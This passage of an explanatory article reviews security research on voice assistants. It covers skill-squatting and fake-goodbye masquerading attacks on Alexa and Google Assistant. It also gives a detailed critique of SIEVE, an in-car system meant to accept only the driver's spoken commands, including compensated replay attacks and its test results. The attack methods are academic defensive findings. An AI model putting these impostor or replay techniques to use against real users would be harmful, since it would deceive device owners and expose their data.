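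Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, measured such errors on an Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini. (They are not the group behind DolphinAttack.) They took 100 skills from each company's store and had five people and two synthetic speech services ask for each one by name in a quiet room. When an assistant misheard a name every time, the researchers created a skill with the misheard name and tried again.

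| | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requests misheard, human voices | 45% | 10% |
| Requests misheard, synthetic voices | 23% | 7% |
| Skills misheard every time, synthetic voices | 17 of 100 | 4 or 7 of 100, depending on the voice |
| Requests for those skills that opened the impostor | 64% | 55% |

For example, a request for "Florida snake quiz" opened "Florida state quiz". The last row covers only the skills that were easiest to hijack, so most skills were not vulnerable in this way, though at least one in ten Alexa skills was.

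Attackers could exploit polite phrasing even more easily. Alexa opened the skill with the longest name that matched the request, so "open Sleep Sounds please" could start a skill called "Sleep Sounds Please". In a survey of 105 Echo owners, 64% said they might phrase a request that way. The researchers made impostors of ten skills by adding "please" to their names, and Alexa opened the impostor every time. Adding "please" didn't work on Google Assistant, but the misspelling "plese", which sounds the same, worked for all ten.

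Zhang and colleagues published harmless imitations of a popular Alexa skill for sleep sounds, and more than 2,699 people opened them within a month. Some may have found the imitations in the store and not wanted the original, but many had probably opened the wrong skill. Users of the four skills with borrowed names left without playing anything between 0.45 and 0.87 times each on average, compared with 0.11 times for a similar skill with an unrelated name. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019) notes that users may also blame the genuine skill for an impostor's poor service.

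A scan of 19,670 Alexa skills found 4,718 with names similar enough to another skill's to pose a risk. Most of these are probably coincidences, since 66 skills were called "cat facts". Lentzsch and colleagues later examined more than 90,000 skills and, according to Esposito and colleagues, found no systematic squatting.

### Skills that only pretend to close

Once open, a malicious skill can pose as the assistant or as another skill, which Zhang and colleagues call voice masquerading. In the simplest version, the skill says "Goodbye" and keeps running. About three quarters of Echo owners in the survey relied on a farewell or silence to tell that a skill had closed, and only a quarter relied on the device's light. Saying "stop" didn't help much, because Alexa passed the command to the skill and relied on the skill to close itself. "Exit" would have forced the skill to close, but only 14% of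 Alexa users said they used that word, compared with 91% for "stop".

After its false goodbye, a test skill played silent audio to keep the assistant from closing it. The skill stayed open for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 on Google Assistant, or 192 and 384 with another silent clip. If the device picked up speech, the skill received the words and the waiting period restarted, so a family talking nearby could keep it running indefinitely. The security firm Checkmarx also built an Alexa skill that let outsiders listen in on users' conversations. Digital Trends' *Amazon has fixed a bug that allowed hackers to listen in* reports that Amazon fixed the flaw.

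A skill can also pretend to hand the user over to another skill. About a quarter of the owners surveyed had tried to start a second skill while using a first, though neither assistant allowed this. A malicious skill could respond to such a request by posing as the second skill and asking for an address or a PIN. Google Assistant announced each new skill with a spoken phrase and a short jingle, but study participants didn't notice the difference when they heard a recording of both instead.

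Checking skills before publication gives limited protection, because a skill runs on its developer's own server and the developer can change it after approval. The approval process was also lax. *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) describes a study in which Amazon approved hundreds of rule-breaking skills submitted by researchers, and says that approval depended on how each reviewer interpreted the rules.

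### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

These experiments predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, so their success rates apply to older software. Amazon fixed some of the flaws that the attacks used. In June 2023 Google shut down third-party voice apps of the kind that Zhang and colleagues had tested, so attackers can no longer use them for squatting or masquerading on Google's speakers.

Squatting on Alexa is harder to judge. The language models behind Alexa+ might be less likely to pick the wrong skill because of an extra "please", but they might also make that mistake for new reasons. The 2018 tests can't settle this, because their results depended on how Alexa matched names at the time.

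False activations almost certainly still happen, since any detector that tolerates accents and background noise will sometimes accept the wrong word. Their consequences may even have grown. WashU (Washington University in St. Louis) reports that Amazon has withdrawn the option to process voice commands on the device, which three Echo models had offered, so all commands now go to its cloud. With Google's Continued Conversation, the speaker may respond to television dialogue just after an answer if it sounds like a request, even if nothing in it sounds like "Hey Google".

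## How does SIEVE decide whose command a car should obey?

SIEVE accepts a command only if a living person spoke it from the driver's seat. Shu Wang, Jiahao Cao, Kun Sun and Qi Li (2020), of George Mason University in Virginia and Tsinghua University in Beijing, designed it with self-driving cars in mind, where a spoken command can change the destination or take control back from the self-driving system. *SIEVE* runs three checks on the sound of each command, without considering what the words mean, and rejects any command that fails one.

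| Check | What SIEVE looks for | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | Copies of the same sound arriving at different moments | A command played through several car loudspeakers |
| Human voice | Missing bass, or a waveform with too many tiny wiggles | A phone or a single car loudspeaker |
| Direction | A delay between two microphones | A passenger |

### Whom SIEVE trusts

Wang and colleagues assume that the driver never gives a malicious command. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the electronic control unit, the onboard computer that would run SIEVE. They distrust everything else in the cabin:

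- The car's loudspeakers may play a song, a CD or a phone call that contains a command. The attacker can use one loudspeaker or several, and can hide the command in music.
- A phone may play a command through its own loudspeaker, whether it belongs to the driver or a passenger.
- A passenger may speak a command. This could be a child playing around or an adult imitating the driver. Passengers may also bring equipment that sends commands by ultrasound.

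The group did not rely on speaker verification, partly because voices can be imitated and methods for telling them apart become unreliable in a noisy car. Instead, they looked for physical properties of the sound, such as where it came from.

Because SIEVE trusts the driver completely, it would have accepted the command that switched off the headlights of the Lynk & Co Z20, which the driver really did give. It would also reject a passenger's harmless request to change the song.

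This threat model excludes people outside the car. It includes ultrasound, but none of the three checks tests for it specifically. Once a microphone has turned a hidden command back into speech, only the command's spectrum or direction could reveal it.

### Copies from several loudspeakers

When a car plays a command through all four of its loudspeakers, each microphone receives the same speech four times. The copies arrive at slightly different moments because the loudspeakers are at different distances. With *m* loudspeakers, the recorded signal is

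$$x(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} A_i\, s(n - N_i)$$

where *s* is the command, *n* counts the samples, and *A*ᵢ and *N*ᵢ are the strength and the delay of each copy. Suppose one loudspeaker is 0.8 metres from the microphone and another 1.4 metres. Sound needs 1.7 milliseconds for the extra 0.6 metres, which is 167 samples at SIEVE's sampling rate of 96,000 per second. A person's voice comes from one place, so apart from reflections it arrives only once.

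This check comes first because methods for recognising a loudspeaker usually assume a single source, and several overlapping copies can upset them.

SIEVE finds the copies by comparing the recording with delayed versions of itself. Raw speech is poorly suited to this because it changes so little from one sample to the next that it almost perfectly matches a version of itself shifted by two or three samples. SIEVE therefore first uses three stages to reduce the speech to a series of sharp pulses.

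**The linear prediction residual.** In a vowel, the vocal folds snap shut a hundred times a second or more, and each closure sends a pulse into the throat and mouth, which ring like a struck bottle. The ringing is easy to predict from the samples just before it, but the pulse is not. Linear prediction estimates each sample as a weighted sum of earlier ones and keeps only the error:

$$e(n) = x(n) + \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x(n-k)$$

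SIEVE predicts each sample from the previous 12, so *p* is 12. The weights *a*ₖ minimize the overall error, and the prediction is the sum with its sign reversed. The residual, which is what remains after subtracting the prediction, is large when the vocal folds close and at the start of a burst such as "p" or "t". Yegnanarayana, KumaraSwamy and Prasanna used the same idea in *Separation of Multispeaker Speech Using Excitation Information* to separate three people talking at once. They also predicted from 12 samples, but at 8,000 samples per second, so their samples covered 1.5 milliseconds. SIEVE's cover only an eighth of a millisecond, which may leave more of the ringing in the residual.

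**The Hilbert envelope.** A pulse in the residual can point up or down. When the comparison multiplies an upward pulse by a downward one, the result is negative and counts against a match. Yegnanarayana and colleagues avoided this with the Hilbert envelope, and SIEVE does the same:

$$h(n) = \sqrt{e^2(n) + e_h^2(n)}$$

Here *e*ₕ is the Hilbert transform of *e*, which delays every frequency component by a quarter of a cycle. For a steady tone, *e* is a cosine and *e*ₕ is a sine, so the envelope is flat because cos² + sin² = 1. A pulse, whether positive or negative, becomes a positive bump in the envelope.

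**Local enhancement.** Weak bumps can still produce false matches, so SIEVE exaggerates the strong ones. It squares the envelope and divides by its average over the surrounding 2,001 samples, about 21 milliseconds:

$$g(n) = \frac{h^2(n)}{\frac{1}{2M+1}\sum_{k=n-M}^{n+M} h(k)}, \qquad M = 1000$$

If the background level and the local average are both about 1, a bump of height 5 becomes 25 and the background stays at 1. Dividing by the local average limits the influence of loud passages, so a passage that is twice as loud counts twice as much, rather than four times as much as it would with squaring alone.

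### The rule for rejecting several sources

SIEVE then cuts *g* into segments of 512 samples and calculates how well each segment matches the signal *s* samples later or earlier. This is the autocorrelation:

$$C(s) = \frac{\sum_n g(n)\,g(n+s)}{\sqrt{\sum_n g^2(n)\,\sum_n g^2(n+s)}}, \qquad -S \le s \le S$$

The search range *S* has to cover the longest delay that can occur between two copies. In the test car, the distances from the loudspeakers to the microphones differed by at most 1.5 metres, so

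$$S > \frac{1.5\ \text{m}}{345\ \text{m/s}} \times 96{,}000\ \text{samples/s} \approx 417\ \text{samples}$$

Wang and colleagues searched 512 samples in each direction, enough for a difference of 1.84 metres.

For each segment, SIEVE records the delay *p*ᵢ with the highest peak. These delays should be close to zero for a single voice but scattered for several loudspeakers, because different pairs of copies line up at different delays. SIEVE then calculates *P*, the share of segments whose peak lies within a small distance of zero, and treats the sound as a single source if *P* is at least 0.33, a threshold chosen after 42 experiments. A one-second command contains 187 complete segments if they do not overlap, so at least 62 of them must peak near zero.

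As written, though, this formula cannot distinguish one source from several. At *s* = 0 it compares each segment with itself and gives exactly 1, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no other delay can give a higher value. Every segment would peak at zero, *P* would always be 1, and four loudspeakers would pass as one voice. SIEVE did detect four loudspeakers in its tests, so the program must handle the peak at zero in a way the paper doesn't describe. The group released the source code on GitHub under shuwang127's *Secure In-Vehicle Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, which is the obvious place to look for this detail.

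A related method avoids the problem by comparing two different recordings, which have no automatic match at zero. In *Determining number of speakers from multispeaker speech signals using excitation source information*, Swamy, Murty and Yegnanarayana (2007) used two microphones set apart from each other to count the people talking in a room.

The sound of a voice also repeats at regular intervals, which could cause false alarms. Someone speaking at a pitch of 200 Hz produces a pulse every 480 samples, which is inside the search range. At 110 Hz, the pulses are 873 samples apart, well outside it. Any pitch above 187.5 Hz falls within the range, including the voices of many women and most children. Their regular pulses might look like delayed copies, so this check could treat female drivers worse than male drivers.

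The reverse error occurs when two loudspeakers are almost equally far from the microphone, as the two front ones may be. Their copies of the sound arrive together and look like one source. Wang and colleagues accept this error because the direction check may still reject the sound.

The model also has no term for a driver who speaks while the radio is on. The microphone then picks up one voice and several copies of the music. The car would probably have to remove the music first with acoustic echo cancellation.

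### A person or a loudspeaker?

An attacker can get past the first check by using one loudspeaker, so SIEVE next tests whether a single-source sound came from a person, starting with the bass frequencies.

Most of the power in a human voice is at low frequencies. A small loudspeaker reproduces these badly because it cannot move enough air, and its output falls off below roughly 500 Hz. A played-back voice therefore contains the same frequencies as the original in different proportions. SIEVE measures this with one ratio:

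$$R = \frac{\text{power between 85 Hz and 2 kHz}}{\text{total power}}$$

The sound passes if *R* is above 0.96, the threshold the group chose. For example, a voice might have 99.6% of its power in the low band and 0.4% above it. If a loudspeaker weakens the low band by 12 dB overall, the power in that band falls from 99.6 units to about 6.3, while the power above it stays at 0.4. The ratio drops from 0.996 to 0.94, so SIEVE rejects the sound.

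The threshold leaves little margin for unusual speech. The vocal folds do not vibrate in a whisper, so much of the bass is missing, and SIEVE might well mistake a whispering driver for a loudspeaker.

The physical argument fits phones better than cars, because a large door loudspeaker can reproduce most of the voice range without much loss. The group's measurements in a second paper from the same year, *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020), also suggest this. Phones and tablets weakened the bass as expected, but a Bose loudspeaker with separate drivers for high and low sounds had a more complicated response, and a television's response rose and fell with frequency.

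### Compensating for the loudspeaker

An attacker who knows how strongly a loudspeaker reproduces each frequency can alter the recording beforehand, boosting whatever the loudspeaker is going to lose. If *A*(*f*) is the strength of a component in the original voice and *K*(*f*) the loudspeaker's response, the attacker divides by *K* and the loudspeaker multiplies by it again:

$$\frac{A(f)}{K(f)} \times K(f) = A(f)$$

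If the loudspeaker reduces a 200 Hz component to a quarter of its strength, for example, the attacker first makes it four times as strong. The sound that reaches the car has almost the same spectrum as the live voice, so *R* no longer reveals the replay. The group calls this a modulated replay attack.

In the companion paper, Wang and colleagues tested the attack against eight earlier detection methods that examined the spectrum. Most had caught about 90% of ordinary replays, but they caught only about 10% of the compensated ones. Other researchers rebuilt the attack for *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) and also obtained a spectrum close to that of genuine speech.

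SIEVE's answer is to look at the shape of the waveform as well. A sound is a sum of tones, each with a strength and a phase, its position within the cycle at the start. The loudspeaker changes both, and the attacker corrects only the strength. If the loudspeaker shifts a tone of strength *A* by a small angle ψ, the difference from the original is

$$A\sin(\theta+\psi) - A\sin\theta = 2A\sin\frac{\psi}{2}\,\cos\!\left(\theta+\frac{\psi}{2}\right)$$

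where θ is the tone's position in its cycle at a given moment. A shift of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, leaves an error a tenth as strong as the tone. The group expects the errors from all the tones to add up to ringing, small oscillations that people cannot hear.

To detect the ringing, SIEVE counts local extrema, which are samples higher or lower than both neighbours. The sequence 0, 3, 5, 5.2, 5, 3, 0 has one. Changing three of its values by no more than 0.2 gives 0, 3, 5.2, 5.1, 5.2, 3, 0, which has three, although the two curves look nearly the same. SIEVE then divides the number of extrema by the number of samples to get the local extrema ratio, which rises from 14% to 43% in this example. It rejects a sound when the ratio exceeds 35%.

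| Sound | Share of power in the low band | Local extrema ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living person | High | Low | Passes |
| Ordinary replay | Too low | Low | Rejected |
| Compensated replay | High | Too high | Rejected |

### Do phase errors explain the extra extrema?

The group argues that an attacker cannot correct the phase because nobody can measure a loudspeaker's phase response accurately. They give three reasons: the sound takes time to reach the measuring microphone, the microphone also shifts the phase, and most loudspeakers do not emit all frequencies at the same moment. The travel time matters less than this suggests, because an error in the distance delays every frequency equally and leaves the shape of the wave unchanged.

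They also present a proof that replayed sound must contain ringing. It does show that phase errors change the waveform, but not that the number of extrema has to rise. Consider a tone with a second one added at three times the frequency and a fifth of the strength:

$$\sin t + 0.2\sin(3t + \varphi)$$

This wave has two extrema per cycle when φ = 180° and six when φ = 0, though its spectrum is the same in both cases. A phase error can therefore add or remove extrema.

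The threshold raises another doubt. A tone has two extrema per cycle, so a sound with nothing above 4 kHz has at most 8,000 per second, or 8% of SIEVE's samples. A ratio of 35% is 33,600 extrema per second, which requires some content above 16.8 kHz. Phase errors in the speech band cannot push the ratio past the threshold by themselves, because shifting the phase of a tone does not create new frequencies. Most of what SIEVE counts must therefore be faint noise or distortion far above the speech.

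Wang and colleagues name other causes in the companion paper. Rounding errors build up when the attacker's software estimates the loudspeaker's response, the Fourier transform works on stretches of limited length, and the joins between processed stretches may not be smooth. These seem more likely to me than the phase errors.

The artefacts also matter for security because they arise in the attacker's software, and a more careful attacker might avoid some of them. The group replies that weakening the artefacts would not help the attacker, since an extremum counts however small it is. But extrema caused by harmless background noise count too, and two thirds of the values in a purely random series are local extrema.

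The test also depends on SIEVE's unusually high sampling rate. At the 16,000 samples per second common in speech recognition, a plain 4 kHz tone has a ratio of 50%, so the 35% threshold would not work. DualGuard, the more elaborate detector in the companion paper, counts extrema over 20 different window sizes. It recognised about 98% of compensated replays under good conditions, but its accuracy fell to around 85% in the worst case at 44,100 samples per second.

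### Finding the driver's seat

A sound that passes as a human voice may still come from a passenger, so SIEVE finally measures its direction with two microphones 5 centimetres apart at the front of the car. Unless the sound arrives exactly from the side, it reaches one microphone slightly before the other, a delay called the time difference of arrival (TDOA).

Let α be the angle between the direction of the sound and the line through the two microphones. The sound travels an extra distance of *D* cos α to the farther microphone, where *D* is the spacing. With the speed of sound *v* and the sampling rate *f*, the delay in samples is

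$$\Delta N = \frac{D\cos\alpha \cdot f}{v}$$

and solving for the angle gives

$$\alpha = \arccos\left(\frac{\Delta N \cdot v}{D \cdot f}\right)$$

The formula treats the sound paths to the two microphones as parallel. This introduces very little error at the distances in a car. Even for a mouth 30 centimetres away, it changes the delay by less than a tenth of a sample.

The delay is longest when the sound travels along the line through the microphones, so that cos α = 1:

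$$\Delta N_{\max} = \frac{0.05\ \text{m} \times 96{,}000\ \text{samples/s}}{345\ \text{m/s}} \approx 13.9\ \text{samples}$$

All possible directions therefore have to fit between about −14 and +14 samples, and they do not fit evenly:

| Delay in samples | Angle away from the perpendicular |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 1 | 4.1° |
| 2 | 8.3° |
| 6 | 25.5° |
| 10 | 46.0° |
| 13 | 69.1° |
| 13.9 | 90° |

Near the perpendicular, a one-sample change in delay changes the angle by about 4 degrees, but reducing the longest delay by one sample changes it by about 22 degrees. This is because the cosine is steep around 90° and almost flat near 0° and 180°.

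Wang and colleagues therefore turn the pair of microphones about 45 degrees, so that the driver's seat lies perpendicular to the line between them. The driver's voice then reaches both microphones at the same time, and SIEVE is most precise in the driver's direction, where precision matters most. If the pair pointed straight at the driver, a one-sample error could shift the voice's estimated direction by 22 degrees. In a right-hand-drive car, the maker would mirror the arrangement.

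### Measuring the delay

SIEVE measures the delay only if more than 57% of the sound's power lies between 85 Hz and 4 kHz, because noise makes the result unreliable. It removes the higher frequencies and then slides one recording along the other to find the best match:

$$C_{12}(s) = \sum_n y_1(n-s)\,y_2(n)$$

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the filtered signals from the two microphones. If a click reaches the second microphone at sample 100 and the first at sample 106, the sum is largest at *s* = −6. With this arrangement, every passenger's voice produces a negative delay. In one of the group's measurements, the person behind the driver came closest to the driver's direction, with a delay of −6.

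SIEVE attributes the voice to the driver if the delay is no more than 2 samples either way, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees to each side. A driver whose mouth is 90 centimetres from the microphones can therefore move about 13 centimetres to each side and still be identified as the driver.

Two microphones can measure the angle of a sound source but not its distance or height. A delay of zero between them fits every point on a plane that runs through the driver's head towards the side of the car. A phone in the driver's hand may lie on that plane, so the human-voice check has to reject the phone's audio. A person at the driver's open window may also lie on it, and none of the three checks would necessarily stop that person.

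This step also needs the high sampling rate. At 16,000 samples per second, the longest delay would be 2.3 samples, and the delays for the driver and the person behind would differ by only one sample. Software can estimate fractions of a sample by interpolation, and wider microphone spacing would lengthen the delays, but the published design depends on fast sampling.

### When somebody leans over

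A driver who leans on the armrest can move out of the narrow range of directions, and a back-seat passenger who leans forward can come close to it. For these cases, Wang and colleagues add a check that allows a wider range but also compares voices. It compares only recordings of the wake word, "Hi, SIEVE", so that the words are the same each time.

SIEVE divides the spectrum from 0 to 2 kHz into ten bands and records the level in each. It compares the result with an earlier wake word that it attributed to the driver, and accepts the new one if two conditions hold:

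$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(v_j^{\text{new}} - v_j^{\text{old}}\right)^2} < 0.081 \quad\text{and}\quad |\alpha - 90^\circ| < 45^\circ$$

If every band differs by 0.02, the first expression equals 0.063 and the voice passes. If every band differs by 0.03, it equals 0.095 and the voice fails.

The 45-degree limit, which corresponds to a delay of 9.8 samples, is meant to exclude the seats on the right, but some of those seats fell inside it in the group's measurements. With the car standing and the engine running, the average delay was −11.3 samples (54 degrees) for the front passenger, −8.0 (35 degrees) for the rear right seat and −5.4 (23 degrees) for the rear left, so the limit excludes only the front passenger. On the highway, the front passenger's average delay shrank to −8.9 samples (40 degrees), which is also inside the limit.

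For most passengers, then, this check depends on comparing voices. A passenger who imitates the driver well might pass, which is the weakness the group wanted to avoid by measuring direction. Ten numbers also describe a voice only coarsely, and a cold or a raised voice could change them.

SIEVE compares each wake word with one it accepted before, so if it once mistakes a passenger for the driver, that passenger's voice may become the reference for the next comparison. Errors in the angle do not carry over in this way, because SIEVE always measures it from the driver's normal position. In a car that accepts commands without a wake word, SIEVE would have no fixed phrase to compare.

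## How well did SIEVE work in a real car?

In its 2020 tests, SIEVE worked fairly well while the car stood still, but on the highway its first check often misclassified one sound source as several. By a rough estimate, the whole system would have accepted about 93% of the driver's commands in a stationary car and only about half at highway speed. The tests were small and left out some of the attacks SIEVE is meant to stop.

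### The test car

Wang and colleagues tested SIEVE in a four-seat Toyota Camry with four loudspeakers. They also used three phones as loudspeakers: an iPhone X, a Google Nexus 5 and a Xiaomi Mi 4. They recorded the sound with a portable two-microphone recorder and ran SIEVE on a laptop because they could not modify the car's control unit.

The researchers tested SIEVE with the car idling, on local streets at about 20 mph (32 km/h), and on highways at about 50 mph (80 km/h). Traffic on many highways is faster, and therefore noisier.

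SIEVE ran fast enough. It took 214 milliseconds on average to process a recording, including 134 for the first check, and used 144 MB of memory. The code was slow MATLAB, so a rewritten version would probably be faster. DualGuard, a related detector from the same group, needed only 5.5 milliseconds to process every 32 milliseconds of sound on a small voice-assistant board.

### One loudspeaker or several?

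For the first check, the group played speech through different combinations of the car's loudspeakers and made 42 recordings in each condition. The paper gives only percentages, but just one split of the 42 recordings fits them all: 12 each with one, two and three loudspeakers, and 6 with four. The numbers of correct answers were therefore:

| Loudspeakers playing | Idling | Local streets | Highway |
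|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Two | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Three | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Four | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Total | 35 of 42 (83.3%) | 31 of 42 (73.8%) | 30 of 42 (71.4%) |

The whole drop in accuracy between idling and highway driving came from the recordings with a single loudspeaker (first row). SIEVE caught 23 of the 30 recordings with several loudspeakers in each condition. On the highway, it mistook a single loudspeaker for several in 5 of 12 recordings, because road noise added peaks that looked like delayed copies. A driver's voice is also a single source, so this kind of error would block genuine commands. SIEVE classified 30 of the 42 highway recordings correctly, the same number as a program that always answered "several" would have.

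Twelve recordings are too few for a precise figure. With 7 of 12 correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 85%. The decline is harder to explain by chance. If noise made no difference, all five errors would fall among the highway recordings only about once in 54 times.

Wang and colleagues attribute the misses with two loudspeakers to the front pair and the rear pair, because the two copies of the sound from each pair reach the microphone almost together. There are six possible pairs, so if the group recorded each pair twice, these two would account for all four misses while the car was idling. The group does not report testing whether the direction check would catch these misses.

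The group also seems to have chosen the threshold for this check using the same recordings it used to measure accuracy. It set the value "through 42 experiments" and then reported an accuracy of 83.3%, which is exactly the result for the idling car. That result is probably slightly too high, and the street and highway figures are a fairer test.

### Telling a person from a loudspeaker

The second check performed better. It was right in 97.46% of cases with the car idling, 96.75% on local streets and 94.20% on the highway. According to Wang and colleagues, noise mainly disturbed the count of local extrema, because it adds small wiggles to the waveform, and had less effect on the test for missing bass.

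They do not say how many recordings these figures cover or how the errors were divided. An accuracy of 94.20% means that SIEVE misclassified nearly 6% of the recordings. Those errors could be real voices it rejected, which would annoy drivers, loudspeaker recordings it accepted, which would let attackers in, or a mixture of the two.

Road noise could cause both errors. Rumble below 85 Hz counts as power outside the voice band, so a little of it can make a real voice fail. Noise inside the band can make a loudspeaker pass. Suppose a replay has 94% of its power in the low band, below SIEVE's threshold of 96%. If the road adds noise in that band with two thirds of the replay's total power, the share rises to 96.4% and SIEVE accepts the sound.

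The thresholds for this check probably also came from the test data, but that matters less here because 97.3% of the human voices the group measured had more than 99.5% of their power in the low band, well clear of the threshold. A bigger concern is that the result might not hold for other phones, cars and voices.

DualGuard's results give some reason for doubt, because it uses a related but not identical measure of how much power lies at low frequencies. SIEVE's version recognised 99.05% of ordinary replays, while DualGuard's recognised 89% to 91% in a quiet laboratory, depending on the device. When Wang and colleagues tested DualGuard on two public collections of replay recordings, its accuracy was 87.13% and 83.80%.

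DualGuard's noise tests were also mild. Even in the noisiest, the signal-to-noise ratio was 40 dB, which means the speech was 10,000 times as powerful as the noise. Accuracy still fell by 3.2 percentage points. SIEVE's accuracy fell by about the same amount between idling and highway driving, where the noise must have been much stronger relative to the speech. The second check may handle noise better than DualGuard, or the people in the car may have spoken loudly or close to the recorder.

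### Telling the driver from a passenger

The direction check was 96.76% accurate, with 2.86% false positives and 4.44% false negatives. The paper does not define these terms, but the three figures are consistent only if about a quarter of the test material counted as "positive". That would make sense if the positives were the driver's voice in a car with four seats. If so, SIEVE accepted 2.86% of the passengers' speech and rejected 4.44% of the driver's.

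These percentages describe short segments of sound, not whole commands. The group tested 2,437 segments of 512 samples (about 5 milliseconds) each, which add up to only 13 seconds of sound if they do not overlap. The paper does not explain how SIEVE combines the segments of a command into one decision. A majority vote would correct scattered errors, but it would not help if a passenger leaned into the driver's zone and most segments were wrong in the same way.

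The measured delays also seem too spread out for such good results. With the car idling, the driver's delay averaged −0.11 samples, with a standard deviation (how far values typically lie from the average) of 4.15. If the delays followed a bell curve, only about 45% of the driver's segments would fall within SIEVE's limit of 2 samples either way, but the reported error rate implies more than 95%.

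A few extreme values could explain the difference. SIEVE searched for delays of up to 64 samples, although no real direction can produce more than 14. If nearly all the driver's segments had delays close to zero and about one in 85 had a random delay in that range, the standard deviation would be about 4, and the accuracy could still be as high as reported. Discarding the impossible delays would also make SIEVE's check more reliable.

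The driver's results on the highway are harder to explain. The standard deviation fell to 2.11, so the measurements became more consistent as the noise increased. Wang and colleagues say that noise pulls the delays towards zero. The passengers' averages did move that way, but the driver's moved away from zero, to 1.09. A driver who sat slightly further forward or to the left would produce such a shift.

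The group also checked how much the position of the speaker's mouth matters:

- **Distance.** From 3 feet (about 90 centimetres) the error stayed below 2 samples, but it grew at 2 feet or less. The group blames the assumption of parallel sound paths, but its effect is too slight to explain this. Small errors in placing the source are a likelier cause. At 1 foot, a sideways error of 3 centimetres changes the delay by about 1.4 samples.
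- **Height.** A source up to 2 feet above or below the microphones caused errors of less than 3 samples, and almost none in the driver's direction. For passengers, a difference in height brings the delay closer to zero, so they look slightly more like the driver.
- **Posture.** The driver sat normally, forward, back, left and right, with four measurements each. Most of the delays were below 3 samples, so SIEVE would have accepted the driver in most of these positions but not all.

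For drivers who lean further, SIEVE compares the sound of the wake word with an earlier one. In a test of all 3,600 combinations of 60 recordings from six people, it made 262 errors, an accuracy of 92.72%. But if each person made ten recordings, five in every six combinations involved two different people, so a program that labeled every combination "different" would have been right 83% of the time.

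### What happens to the driver's command?

A command has to pass all three checks, so their errors add up. Wang and colleagues report no test of the complete system. The last row is this author's rough estimate, based on their separate results, of how often the system would accept a genuine command.

| Check | Idling | Local streets | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the voice as a single source | 100% | 83.3% | 58.3% |
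| Accepts it as human | 97.5% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Accepts it as the driver's | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Accepts the command (estimate) | 93% | 77% | 52% |

On the highway, the driver would have to repeat roughly every second command. The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The checks err independently. This matters little here. Even if their errors always coincided, or never did, the highway figure would still lie between 48% and 58%.
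- A driver's voice does as well in the first check as a recording from one car loudspeaker. The group tested this check only with loudspeakers. Drivers tend to raise their voices in noise, which might help, but high voices might do worse.
- The second check is as accurate for real voices as it is overall.
- The result for short segments holds for whole commands, and is the same at every speed.

The small number of recordings makes the highway estimate even less certain. It would be about 25% if the true rate for single sources were 28%, and about 76% if that rate were 85%. Still, the separate accuracies make SIEVE look far better than it is, especially the 96.76% for identifying the driver, which applies only to sounds that have already passed two other checks.

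A lower threshold in the first check would let more of the driver's commands through on the highway, but SIEVE would also miss more loudspeakers. The car measures its speed, so SIEVE could adjust the threshold to match, but the group did not test this.

### Attacks missing from the test

Wang and colleagues conclude that SIEVE can defeat various adversarial voice commands, but they played only ordinary and compensated recordings of speech. Their threat model includes commands hidden in songs or sent by ultrasound, but they report no test of either.

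SIEVE might well stop a command hidden in a song, because it checks where a sound comes from, not what words it contains. But stereo music differs from the test recordings: the left and right loudspeakers play different signals, so the microphone does not receive four copies of the same sound. An attacker could also put the command in only one channel, so that only the loudspeakers on one side play it. The first check missed a third of the recordings with two loudspeakers, even with the car idling.

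Ultrasound is a bigger gap, since none of the checks tests for it. *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2021 paper on the same problem, starts from such an attack, in which one car closely follows another and sends it inaudible commands.

The driver's own phone is a more ordinary threat. It can be in the same direction as the driver, so only the second check can stop it. If that check errs equally often on voices and recordings, about one replay in 17 would get past it on the highway. A long video could repeat the command many times, but this would help an attacker only if the errors were random and the check did not reject that phone every time. The researchers used three phones but do not give separate results for each or say where in the car they were.

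### The researchers' answers

Wang and colleagues suggest dealing with highway noise through sound-absorbing material, better noise reduction or more microphones. Noise reduction could interfere with the second check, because smoothing the waveform may remove the tiny wiggles that reveal a compensated replay. SIEVE would probably have to run that check on the unprocessed sound. More microphones seem more promising because they could locate a sound in three dimensions, which might distinguish the driver's mouth from a phone in the driver's lap.

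The group also argues that SIEVE would work in other cars. Mirroring the microphones should work for right-hand drive. The claim that the first check "works well on different number of speakers" is less convincing, because the check was right every time with four loudspeakers but missed a quarter to two fifths of the recordings with two or three.

### What came of SIEVE

No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the tests, break SIEVE or build on it directly. *A Systematic Survey of Attack Detection and Prevention* (2022) describes its three steps, and *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (2023), a paper on another kind of voice attack, cites it. In their 2024 survey, Xu and colleagues include DualGuard but not SIEVE. They warn that noise can interfere with liveness detection, and call for a common standard for evaluating attacks and defences. Without one, SIEVE's percentages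 are hard to compare with those of other systems.

There is no sign that a carmaker has adopted SIEVE. Wang and colleagues' project page has the paper, slides and code, and it lists three funders but no industrial partner. The code repository contains no packaged release. A carmaker could still be using similar methods without saying so.

Carmakers may not want a system that accepts commands only from the driver. The organisers of a 2022 in-car speech recognition competition, described in *The ISCSLP 2022 Intelligent Cockpit Speech Recognition Challenge (ICSRC)*, wanted systems to separate overlapping voices so that they could serve passengers too. SIEVE's direction check could help a car serve passengers if the car used it to give each seat different permissions.

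Researchers now have much more material for testing such systems. *AISHELL-5* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 hours of Mandarin speech recorded with several microphones in an electric car, covering more than 60 driving scenarios. Those recordings would suit a new test of SIEVE only if their sampling rate and microphone spacing were close to what its checks require. Otherwise, researchers would need to make new recordings on the road, preferably in more than one car.

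## How else can a device check who is speaking?

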